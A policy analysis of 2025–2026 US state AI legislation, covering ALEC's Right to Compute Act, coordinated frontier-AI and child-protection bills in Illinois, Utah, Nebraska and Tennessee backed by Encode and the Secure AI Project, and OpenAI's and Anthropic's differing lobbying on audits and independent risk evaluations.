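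A developer might never get that far if the right to compute existed only in statute. One legislature generally cannot limit what the next one enacts. An audit law passed in 2027 would have the same legal rank as a Right to Compute Act passed in 2025, and when two statutes truly conflict, courts usually apply the later one. Legislators could remove any doubt by stating in the new law that the audits apply despite the earlier act. They could also declare the audits narrowly tailored in that law, or repeal the right altogether.

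If New Hampshire had adopted CACR 6, a constitutional amendment, courts could have struck down later laws that violated it, and legislators could not have removed the right on their own because that would have required another amendment. The House rejected CACR 6 and a year later passed the statutory version, which would constrain future legislatures much less.

Neither Montana's act nor ALEC's model sets up a review before a law takes effect or specifies who may sue, but supporters have sometimes described the statute as though it did more. Morabito testified that government would have to justify new regulatory burdens before they took effect. Testimony from the libertarian Reason Foundation, *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026), argued that the bill would give innovators a way to seek redress from burdensome laws.

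The statute should have more effect on agencies, cities and counties, which rank below the legislature. A county that restricted private computing, or an agency that wrote AI rules without a clear instruction from the legislature, would have to meet the test. Montana placed the act in a code chapter on state agency actions that affect private property (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, 2025).

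The right could still influence later statutes indirectly, because courts try to read laws as consistent with one another. A judge might interpret a vague audit duty narrowly, for example. Montana's act also declares that the state constitution's protections for property and expression already include a right to own and use computers. Judges don't have to accept the legislature's reading, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

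### The argument over existing law

ALEC's main objection to new AI laws is that existing laws already cover most of the harm. Its *How States Can Help President Trump Usher in a Golden Age* (2025) gives the example of a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded under a 1991 telephone law. The Federal Trade Commission has used ordinary consumer protection law to bring cases against companies that deceived people with AI.

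Morabito also argues that large companies can more easily afford to comply with rules for high-risk AI than small ones can, since those rules can apply to a tool's developer, the company that sells it and every business that uses it. If there is a real gap in the law, ALEC would have legislators ban the specific harmful conduct rather than regulate the technology. Morabito compares this approach with the light regulation of the internet after 1996, which he credits for the industry's growth.

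Supporters of AI-specific laws reply that enforcement under existing law is slow when people can't see the harm. A rejected tenant may not know that software scored the application, let alone that the score was biased. Impact assessments and notices are meant partly to reveal discrimination so that existing laws can be applied to it. ALEC's reliance on existing law works better for a fake robocall, because the call itself is evidence.

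Catastrophic risk is even harder for ALEC's approach to address. Lawsuits and fines can't undo a disaster, and, as Senator Gu warned at NCSL, the damage might exceed what the developer could pay. Existing law also gives a state few ways to learn, before something goes wrong, what a developer found in its own safety tests. Frontier AI laws are mostly designed to get that information early, through safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers.

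ALEC has a stronger argument when it warns that legislators may regulate a problem they have misunderstood. But it also says in the toolkit that today's AI still makes mistakes and that people will have to direct it for the foreseeable future. Later in 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and agents working with little supervision became routine. Anyone who argues for waiting because of AI's current limits has to revise that argument every few months.

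### What ALEC has said about frontier AI laws

ALEC's clearest statement on a frontier AI bill came in June 2024, when ALEC Action (2024) and representatives of eight organizations wrote to California's legislature to oppose SB 1047. ALEC Action warned that the bill could make developers criminally and civilly liable when other people misused their models, and would hold back open-source AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill three months later, after many larger and better-connected opponents had also objected.

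Barkley and Chinault call SB 1047 an example of infringement on the right to compute because it regulated models according to their scale and computing power, before any harm had occurred. They concede that its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers, but they worry about the precedent. The same objection would apply to the computing thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

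ALEC has been less specific about those laws. In its 2025 commentary, it complained that California and Colorado were policing algorithmic bias or, for the sake of safety, "throttling the development of advanced AI models." The toolkit warns of "punitive regulation" in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York but does not name the laws. Illinois' frontier AI law can't be one of them, because it came later that year. ALEC also did not sign the coalition letter against the RAISE Act.

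No model policy in the toolkit, or among those the technology task force added in July 2026, would repeal or replace a frontier AI law. A Texas legislator who wanted to block such a law in 2027 could introduce the Right to Compute Act, but the act would bind agencies and counties far more firmly than it would bind the legislature debating the frontier bill.

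## How AI safety groups place bills in several states

ALEC's toolkit has no bill on frontier models, so legislators who want one have to look elsewhere. In early 2026, sponsors in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills that shared much of their text or design. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes them as combining concerns that AI could cause a catastrophe and that it could harm children. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, lobbied for the bills in at least three of the four states.

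### The two groups

Sneha Revanur founded Encode AI in 2020 and leads it while studying at Stanford. Encode calls itself a youth voice on AI policy. Its work extends beyond frontier models, and it supported the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In 2023 Revanur said that most of Encode's money came from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies. Tax documents for 2024 list $125,000 from Hopelab, which belongs to Omidyar's network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

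The Secure AI Project is a small nonprofit that helps legislators write bills on severe risks from advanced AI. It does not disclose its donors, and nobody has published a list of its grants. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz does most of his giving. The group's known link to Moskovitz is therefore through its staff's careers. Andrew Doris, the analyst who represented the group in all three states, is a former Army officer who once worked for a Democratic senator.

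Both groups had already sponsored California's law, SB 53. In California, an outside organization can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and lobbying for it. Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and its California policy lead had worked for Senator Wiener, who introduced both bills. In New York, Encode supported the RAISE Act. The groups' role in Illinois is harder to establish. The state's frontier law, SB 315, was separate from the two bills discussed here, and the best evidence connecting the groups to those two is the bills' wording.

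### The Illinois and Utah texts

Illinois' SB 3261 is the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Representative Daniel Didech introduced the same text as HB 4705. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The table compares the Illinois and Utah bills as introduced and shows how each provision relates to SB 53.

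| Provision | Illinois SB 3261 | Utah HB 286 | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations | Nearly the same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue of $500 million or more | The same | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same, with a wider clause on weapons | Illinois copies it |
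| Safety framework | SB 53's topics regrouped, plus the use of AI for AI research | SB 53's ten topics, in order | Mostly copied |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The same | Same deadlines, more incidents |
| Internal whistleblower channel | Anonymous, with monthly updates | The same | Copied, but open to more employees |
| Child-protection plan | For large chatbot providers | For large frontier developers that run a chatbot | New |
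| Limit on use and release | No use or release that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk" | None | New |
| Compliance audit | Every year | None | New |
| Largest fine | $1 million, or $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The $1 million is from SB 53 |

Utah's list of what a safety framework must cover follows California's item by item. Illinois also took much of its opening statement on the benefits of AI from California's SB 53, but its drafters replaced the mention of wildfire forecasting with agriculture.

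Some of the small changes make the copied provisions stronger. SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The Illinois and Utah bills would require developers to report the theft even if no one is hurt, and to report an accidental release of the weights as well. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Illinois kept that phrase, while Utah's bill covers any assistance that contributes to such a catastrophe.

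The largest difference between the two bills is the Illinois limit on using and releasing models, which resembles the rule that New York's legislature passed in the first version of the RAISE Act. The limit would have put Illinois's SB 3261 at level 6 of the strength scale, while Utah's bill reached level 3. It would also have covered a developer's internal use of its own model. But the bill did not define "unreasonable", so the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a particular model fell under the limit.

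Illinois also tried to stop developers from passing the audit with an undemanding framework. SB 3261 required a framework that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. The auditor would have reported any passage too vague to check, but the bill did not require an independent risk evaluation.

The child-protection plans were new in both states. They covered chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. A company would have had to describe how it assessed and reduced the risk that its chatbot would cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Utah's bill placed this duty only on large frontier developers. Illinois's bill placed it on any company with $25 million in revenue that provided such a chatbot, including companies that build on someone else's model.

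### Signs of a shared draft

The Illinois bill was probably adapted from a version that covered only frontier developers, as Utah's does. It defines a child safety risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. This definition makes sense in Utah, where only frontier developers have to write a plan for such risks. The Illinois bill would also have required smaller chatbot companies to publish a plan, even though their products could not, by definition, pose these risks. The drafters probably extended the duty to these companies without changing the definition.

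Utah's bill has a similar error. Its first part is called "Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Child Protection", but the whistleblower section calls it "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection". The Illinois and Tennessee titles begin with this second phrase. Utah's bill is dated January 19, three days before Tennessee's sponsor filed, so Utah's drafters could not have copied the phrase from Tennessee's published bill. They were probably working from an unpublished draft.

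The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) is close to both. It covers the same two kinds of company as the Illinois bill, large frontier developers and large chatbot providers, but corrects the definition of child safety risk. It has neither the audit nor the limit on releases. One of its cross-references points to the fifth subsection for information that is in the fourth. In the Illinois bill, that information is in the fifth, because an extra subsection requires frameworks that would prevent unreasonable risk. Someone may have deleted that requirement from a shared draft before the bill reached Nebraska, though the wrong cross-reference could also be an ordinary slip.

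The Nebraska and Illinois bills also went beyond SB 53 in how they would update definitions. California has a state agency recommend changes to the legislature, while these bills would have let the attorney general make the changes by rule, for instance by raising the computing threshold. At the Nebraska hearing, Senator George Dungan asked whether this gave the attorney general power that belonged to the legislature. The sponsor, Senator Tanya Storer, said the bill limited the power to a few terms and offered to consider other wording.

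These similarities are strong evidence that the bills had a common source, but they don't show who wrote it. In testimony transcribed in the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), Doris said he had worked with Storer, her co-sponsor Carolyn Bosn, and child safety and religious groups "to develop LB1083". In Utah, Fiefia's announcement described the bill as "crafted with extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups", but didn't name them.

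### The campaign, step by step

The groups hired lobbyists before legislators introduced the bills. Doris registered in Utah in October 2025, three months before the session. In early January 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired Nebraska lobbyists from the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other. Storer introduced LB 1083 on January 15. Both groups also registered lobbyists in Tennessee before two Republicans introduced the bill there, and they appear to have shared a firm in that state too. The dates and firms come from public filings described in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

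On January 14, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Fiefia, a first-term representative who was running for the state Senate. He unveiled HB 286 five days later, the day before the session began. Around the same time, the Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a Republican former speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for the bill.

The launch announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, quoted Doris and Encode's Adam Billen and cited a poll in which 90 percent of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Encode, which had commissioned the poll with the Secure AI Project's help, then paid for mass text messages that cited the result, accused "an unelected White House bureaucrat" of trying to stifle the will of Utahns, and urged people to press their representatives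 to support the bill.

Storer used a similar poll at Nebraska's February hearing. Of the 500 registered voters surveyed, 85 percent supported safety protocols for "critical risks and child safety". In Tennessee, the groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted another commissioned poll.

The polls show that the whole package, including the child-protection plan, is popular, but they are weak evidence of support for frontier rules in particular. The Utah and Nebraska questions covered catastrophic risks and children together, so a voter who cared only about chatbots could answer yes.

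By mid-March, the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska, not counting their own staff's time. Doris was the first witness after Storer at the Nebraska hearing. In April he spoke to Tennessee's AI Advisory Council about that state's bill. The groups helped with the text and also supplied expertise and political cover, much as ALEC had done for Whisnant in Oregon.

### What the Washington Examiner infers

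The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, concluded that the groups had coordinated their campaigns. This is hard to dispute, since they shared a lobbying firm, worked together on a poll and appeared together in a public announcement.

The newspaper also stressed that Fiefia introduced his bill only days after receiving the donation. The timing is poor evidence that he sponsored the bill in exchange for the money. HB 286 has more than ten pages of statutory text, and the Secure AI Project had been registered in Utah since October, so Fiefia had very probably agreed to sponsor it before January 14. The donation better fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them. But it also gave him, as a candidate, a reason to stay on good terms with a group whose bill he was sponsoring, and voters could reasonably object to that. Fiefia did not respond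 to the newspaper's request for comment.

Its broadest inference was that groups tied to the left had helped divide Republican states from the Trump administration. Some of the evidence is solid, including Encode's grants and the Democratic offices where several of its staff had worked, but some is trivial, such as the pronouns that employees listed on LinkedIn. The article on all three states called $50,000 a considerable sum for state lobbying without comparing it with what technology companies spent in Nebraska.

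Money from liberal donors may have made the campaign possible, but it explains little about why conservatives supported the bills. In Nebraska, the supporters included the attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference, which represents the state's bishops. The 51 Republican legislators who wrote to Trump in March had also defended states' right to pass such bills.

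Billen told the Washington Examiner that Encode was nonpartisan and had worked with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said the group was proud to support legislators of both parties. He added that public support for AI safeguards probably explained much of the "inbound interest" from elected officials, which suggests that legislators often approach the group first. Neither Billen nor the spokesman disputed the dates, the spending or the donation in his reply.

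### Why the sponsors added child protection

Fiefia presented HB 286 together with a bill on minors and chatbots. He told Deseret News (2026) that both came from the same concern: "AI is already shaping kids' lives and the rules just haven't caught up". Storer began her testimony by talking about two teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, then turned to cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

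She also gave a technical reason for combining the subjects. She said the models that could cause a catastrophe also power children's chatbots, and that often even their developers don't fully understand them. That is a good argument for requiring openness from the same companies, but the two risks call for quite different tests. Protecting children requires checking how a chatbot responds to a minor in distress, while preventing a catastrophe requires finding out whether the model can help build a weapon or escape human control. A developer with a good plan for one may still have a poor one for the other.

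Federal policy gave sponsors a more practical reason to include the child-protection plan. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* reports that Storer cited the exception in defense of her bill. Doris made the same argument to Tennessee's advisory council, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). No sponsor has said they included the plan for this reason, but the exception was clearly useful to them.

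It was less clear whether the exception could protect the whole bill. NetChoice, the trade group that had testified on New Hampshire's right to compute, argued that the frontier duties in Tennessee's bill regulated AI development, which the White House did not want states to do. By that argument, a state could keep the child-protection plan but lose the rest of the bill. The White House opposed Utah's bill even though it included a child-protection plan.

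### What child protection did for support

The child-protection plan drew supporters who might not have come to a hearing on catastrophic risk. Seven witnesses spoke for LB 1083 after Storer, and nobody testified against it. Two were members of Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, and another was a pediatrician. Marion Miner of the Catholic Conference said both parts of the bill mattered, but that the conference was there "primarily for the child protection component". Only one of the seven, Doris, spent much time on hacking, biological weapons or loss of control.

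Tennessee's bill, HB 1898, passed the House 94 to 0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Fifteen of its 16 sponsors were Republicans. Legislators had narrowed the bill before the vote, after a White House review.

The plan also gave more companies a reason to get involved. The frontier duties would have applied only to the largest developers, but many ordinary businesses have chatbots. After hearing from several industries, led by banks, Storer offered an amendment to exempt customer-service and business tools. Tennessee's legislators exempted customer service and video games.

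The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the Tennessee and Nebraska bills in CCIA's *HB 1898* (2026) and CCIA's *LB 1083* (2026), though it expressed sympathy for their aims. NetChoice, another technology trade group, objected to both the chatbot duties and the frontier AI duties in Tennessee.

### What it did to the frontier provisions

Adding child protection did not by itself weaken the frontier rules, since Illinois had a child-protection plan along with a yearly audit and a limit on releases. Utah and Nebraska had the plan but neither the audit nor the limit. The weaker bills were in Republican states, where the groups also argued for a lighter approach. Doris told Nebraska's senators that the best course was "to allow AI developers to write their own safety standards" and then hold them to what they had promised. This approach matches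 levels 2 and 3 of the strength scale, roughly what California already required.

The risk was that legislators would keep the popular part and drop the other, and a Nebraska committee then did so. It voted 7 to 0 to send LB 1083 to the floor, but with an amendment that replaced the entire text with another bill, Senator Dave Murman's LB 939. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), the new text dealt only with humanlike chatbots. It would have barred minors from using the chatbots' humanlike features and required companies to put users' interests ahead of profit. Individuals could have sued for up to $10,000 per incident, or for their actual losses if those were greater.

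These chatbot rules were much stricter than the original child-protection plan, and the frontier duties were gone. The unanimous vote is therefore evidence of support for protecting children, but not of legislators' views on safety frameworks or catastrophic risk. LB 1083 died on April 17, and none of the other combined bills became law.

Nebraska's legislators could also protect children without regulating frontier models. At the same hearing, Google and two business groups supported LB 1185, a milder chatbot bill that only the attorney general could enforce. Illinois legislators could regulate frontier models without requiring a child-protection plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026) lists a separate frontier bill whose summary includes safety frameworks and incident reports but no such plan.

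A combined bill therefore helps frontier policy most if its parts stay together until the final vote. The groups could help sponsors introduce such a bill, but once it was in committee, any member could propose splitting it.

### Other groups that supply text or grade bills

Another nonprofit, the Transparency Coalition, supported LB 939, Murman's chatbot bill, and Rob Eleveld testified for it on the coalition's behalf. The coalition promotes AI bills in several states and has worked mostly on chatbots and the disclosure of AI training data. LB 939 displaced the only frontier provisions before the Nebraska committee.

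EPIC, the privacy group that spoke to Maroney's working group, has published a scorecard for grading AI bills. Unlike a draft, a scorecard can be used by sponsors to check a bill from any source and by advocates to criticize one. There is little sign that either group has promoted safety frameworks, incident reports or compliance audits for frontier developers.

Fathom promotes independent verification organizations. Its proposal could lead to outside testing of frontier models, whereas the bills in Nebraska and Utah called only for developers to describe how they used third parties.

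### How this differs from ALEC

ALEC publishes its model policies, so anyone can read the Right to Compute Act and compare a state bill with it. Encode and the Secure AI Project have no comparable public library. Outsiders have to infer the common draft from the bills, using clues like the mistaken definition in Illinois. This makes it harder for opponents to anticipate bills and for a sponsor's colleagues to see that a clause has been removed.

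Working directly with sponsors also lets the groups adapt a bill to each state. Utah's version used the state's existing Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, while Nebraska's relied on the attorney general and set up a fund for children's mental health. A legislator who downloads an ALEC model has to make such changes too, but may not have help.

ALEC's models reach the states with some support because legislators have already voted for them. The AI safety groups have no legislator members to vote on their drafts, so they have to find sponsors and hire people who know the statehouse, such as Curtis in Utah. That takes money in every state, and the relationships are new.

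Older research on copying implies that this method should work best in states like Utah and Nebraska, where legislators have little time or staff. Yet Illinois, which has a more professional legislature, had the most demanding version of the bill. Its legislators may have wanted stronger rules than the groups thought they could get in Republican states.

ALEC's models also last longer than a single campaign. The Right to Compute Act will still be on ALEC's website when the 2027 sessions open, and any member can introduce it without a new lobbying effort. Legislators can now also copy the combined safety and child-protection bills from the four states' websites, but the versions differ, and the two groups have not published one as the model.

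## How AI companies and trade groups promote or resist matching laws

OpenAI wants other states to match the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. It can offer legislators those laws as a model without drafting one itself. Anthropic, its closest rival, wants each new law to be stricter than the last. Several trade groups have fought bills that both companies endorsed, and political committees with industry money have spent millions of dollars on state and congressional races.

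### OpenAI's reverse federalism

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist, described the company's approach to state laws in a May 2026 Politico interview, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, he wanted a "critical mass" of states to pass matching laws that would create a national standard. He never expected to stop regulation in California, New York or Illinois. He said those states were going to pass something, and the only question was what kind of rules they would choose.

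Two months later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed the elements that states should share:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments whose results the developer discloses
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits

These elements fall at levels 2 to 4 of the strength scale. They do not include whistleblower protection, although California's law has it and Lehane included it in his list for a federal law. Whistleblower protection is also the only frontier provision that Connecticut copied.

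Lehane accepted that sponsors often add provisions to win votes, but he warned that without discipline this would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that regulators would struggle to enforce. He thought it would also divert money from safety work, especially at startups. The worry about startups is hard to reconcile with the laws he was praising, which put most of their duties on a few very large developers.

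He was firmest about technical reviews, writing that states should not make national security decisions for the whole country or carry out reviews that federal experts with access to classified systems could do better.

Matching laws save a developer money because the developer sells the same model in every state. If a second state requires the same audit as Illinois, one audit can satisfy both laws, and the second adds very little cost. If it requires a new kind of test instead, the developer has to run that test on the model that customers in all 50 states use. A single large state can therefore raise the standard for the whole country, and OpenAI's plan works only if no large state does so.

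Lehane told Politico he had modeled the plan on data privacy. Lobbyists got nearly identical privacy laws through many statehouses, while Congress never passed one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let individuals sue. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't let individuals sue either. Lehane said this time OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, which could help reverse growing public opposition to AI.

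He also said that governors have the final say on bills that move through the legislature, and that OpenAI had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. Both governors worried that an overly strict law would reduce their states' share of the AI economy.

For a company, lobbying a governor has practical advantages over lobbying a legislature. The company has only one person to persuade, and by the time a bill reaches the governor, its sponsors may have to accept changes or risk a veto. OpenAI was strongest at this stage, which had been the weak point for Maroney's working group.

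It's less clear how the plan would work in Republican states. Lehane suggested that AI safety laws there might put more emphasis on children, an approach that sponsors in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee had already tried.

### Anthropic's plan for stricter laws

Anthropic has generally been more supportive of frontier AI bills. In 2024 it said the benefits of California's SB 1047 probably outweighed its risks (GZERO Media, 2024). OpenAI was among the bill's critics (Tong, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content*).

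In July 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for state or federal law. Under it, the largest developers would publish their plans for managing severe risks and summaries of how they had tested each model, and would protect whistleblowers. They would still largely choose which standards to meet. The proposal falls at levels 2 and 3 of the strength scale, close to the law California passed that autumn. According to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's analysis of a July 2026 Politico report, Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse that law.

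Within a year, Anthropic had decided this approach was too weak. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local lobbying, told Politico, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore." In a WIRED interview the same month, he called the 2025 laws a "really important start" but said policy had to keep up with what the models could do.

Tokmakov describes the strategy as a ratchet. California required published safety frameworks, Illinois added compliance audits, and the Massachusetts Senate then proposed independent risk evaluations. Anthropic supported each step.

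A ratchet needs only one willing state at a time, so it is easier to sustain than a plan that requires every large state to hold back. It can still stall if a legislature tries to do too much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state approaches had failed while more moderate ones became law. Illinois fits that pattern, since it kept the transparency rules and added one substantial requirement.

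Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals call for government to have some way of blocking unsafe models. Fernandez told WIRED that this power should belong to the federal government, though he described the question as an evolving conversation. So neither company was asking states for the release limits at level 6. Anthropic does want states to keep their other powers for now. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal one.

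### The split over Massachusetts

Both companies endorsed Illinois' SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* interpreted their support as a sign that they did not expect the audits to be burdensome.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI endorsed a frontier AI bill in Massachusetts that was milder than the version Anthropic had backed a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. The bill OpenAI endorsed had none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI had accepted tougher enforcement in Illinois than it was supporting in Massachusetts.

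The state Senate then went further with an economic development bill that would require independent risk evaluations at least every 120 days, rather than every six months, and a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Anthropic called the bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

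The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* first reported that OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts Senate's language. On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the House and Senate negotiators and to the provision's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, urging the state to copy Illinois instead. Those dates come from Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

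Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection, which makes sure the brake lights and wipers work. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The two checks do look at different things, but evaluators mostly test a model by using it, as developers already do before a release. A test drive by an independent mechanic would be a closer comparison for the Massachusetts evaluations.

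OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators fear. The Senate's language would not necessarily cause delays, because it sets a regular interval for the evaluations and the state could not use the findings to halt development. But staff who help the evaluators would have less time for the next launch, and a company might hold back a model if it expected a critical public report.

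Frequent model releases are a reason for frequent evaluations. Transformer noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. At that rate, a company would release eight or nine versions between yearly evaluations and about three between evaluations 120 days apart.

Lehane's July argument about federal expertise applies only in part to Massachusetts, which would require developers to hire outside evaluators instead of having state officials test models. The evaluators would still need to be competent and keep dangerous information secure, and a state may be less able than the federal government to judge whether they meet those requirements.

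The AI safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic in supporting the Senate's language. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, said they had recently sent the negotiators a letter of support, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

In August, during the negotiations, Anthropic employees also donated nearly $10,000 to House Speaker Ron Mariano and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Michlewitz was one of the negotiators, and the House version of the bill had no frontier provisions, so he and Mariano were natural people to court. The money came from individuals, and the totals alone do not show that the company organized the donations, but the timing makes it hard to believe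 they were unrelated to the bill.

The chambers had not agreed on a final text by early December, and the deadline was January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

In Massachusetts, OpenAI accepts compliance audits but does not want a state to require independent risk evaluations. It therefore supports convergence up to level 4 of the strength scale, but not to level 5.

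### The four California bills

Three weeks after those letters, OpenAI sounded much more willing to see requirements grow. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on September 9 that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place." He encouraged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on organizations qualified to assess AI risks
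- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on companion chatbots and young people, with age checks, risk assessments and parental controls
- AB 1864, which would make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards

OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills earlier. Lehane said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

The endorsements change the tone but are consistent with the position OpenAI took in Massachusetts. SB 813 creates a way to certify evaluators but does not require frontier developers to use them. Lehane repeated that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, and said California could help build the system in the meantime. In his list of bills that OpenAI had backed, he mentioned only the "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation and omitted the risk evaluations that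 the company was opposing.

OpenAI's endorsements also came too late to strengthen the text of the four bills, which had already passed the legislature. They could still help persuade Governor Newsom to sign the bills. California's November recommendations will be a harder test of OpenAI's support because they include mandatory independent testing. OpenAI would have to decide whether to accept rules that go further than Illinois's from a state it has praised as a model.

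| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Said the benefits probably outweighed the risks |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Tried to weaken it, according to Encode; now lists it as a law it supported | Endorsed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Pressed the governor to match California; now lists it as a law it supported | Backed it |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Backed it | Lobbied against it |
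| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| Massachusetts Senate language (2026) | Supports the audits, opposes the risk evaluations | Endorsed it |

### Encode's charge against OpenAI

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken California's SB 1047 and SB 53. He said the company had also weakened New York's RAISE Act, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's law. Encode and OpenAI were already at odds, and OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

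Encode sponsored both California bills, so it is not neutral. But Lehane's account supports much of the charge, since he counted the influence on both governors as a success. The two men mainly disagree about whether the result was a weaker law or a more consistent one.

New York's final RAISE Act was clearly weaker than the version the legislature had passed. The state dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence," according to *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Others besides OpenAI criticized the bill, and no one can say how much of the change OpenAI caused.

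Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that OpenAI had special influence in California. She said no single stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions and called the suggestion "a slap in the face" to the many people who had worked on the state's laws. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico.

Calvin was surprised that OpenAI endorsed the audits in Illinois. He would have expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits. He called the endorsement "a deliberate reset" after a period of lobbying that had looked haphazard.

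The endorsement looks less generous given OpenAI's position on another bill from the same session. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have given AI developers legal protection when their models cause large-scale harm, and Anthropic lobbied against it. A yearly audit is a small, predictable expense for a company of OpenAI's size, and protection from lawsuits after a disaster could be worth billions of dollars, so a company that cared mostly about its costs could support both bills.

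Wisor, whose group backed SB 315, still thought the audits mattered. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, he said that AI companies currently "grade their own homework" and that the bill would have someone else check whether they keep their commitments.

### Trade groups and investors against the laws

Three technology groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315 even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

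The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak. The argument did identify a real problem, the lack of audit standards, but the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, which leaves time to write them. California's AB 1405 is one attempt to do so. The Business Software Alliance opposed that bill, so the industry has objected both to audits without standards and to a state's effort to write some.

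The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also fought SB 315, but the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. Support from two of the largest frontier developers presumably made it difficult to argue to legislators that the rules were unworkable.

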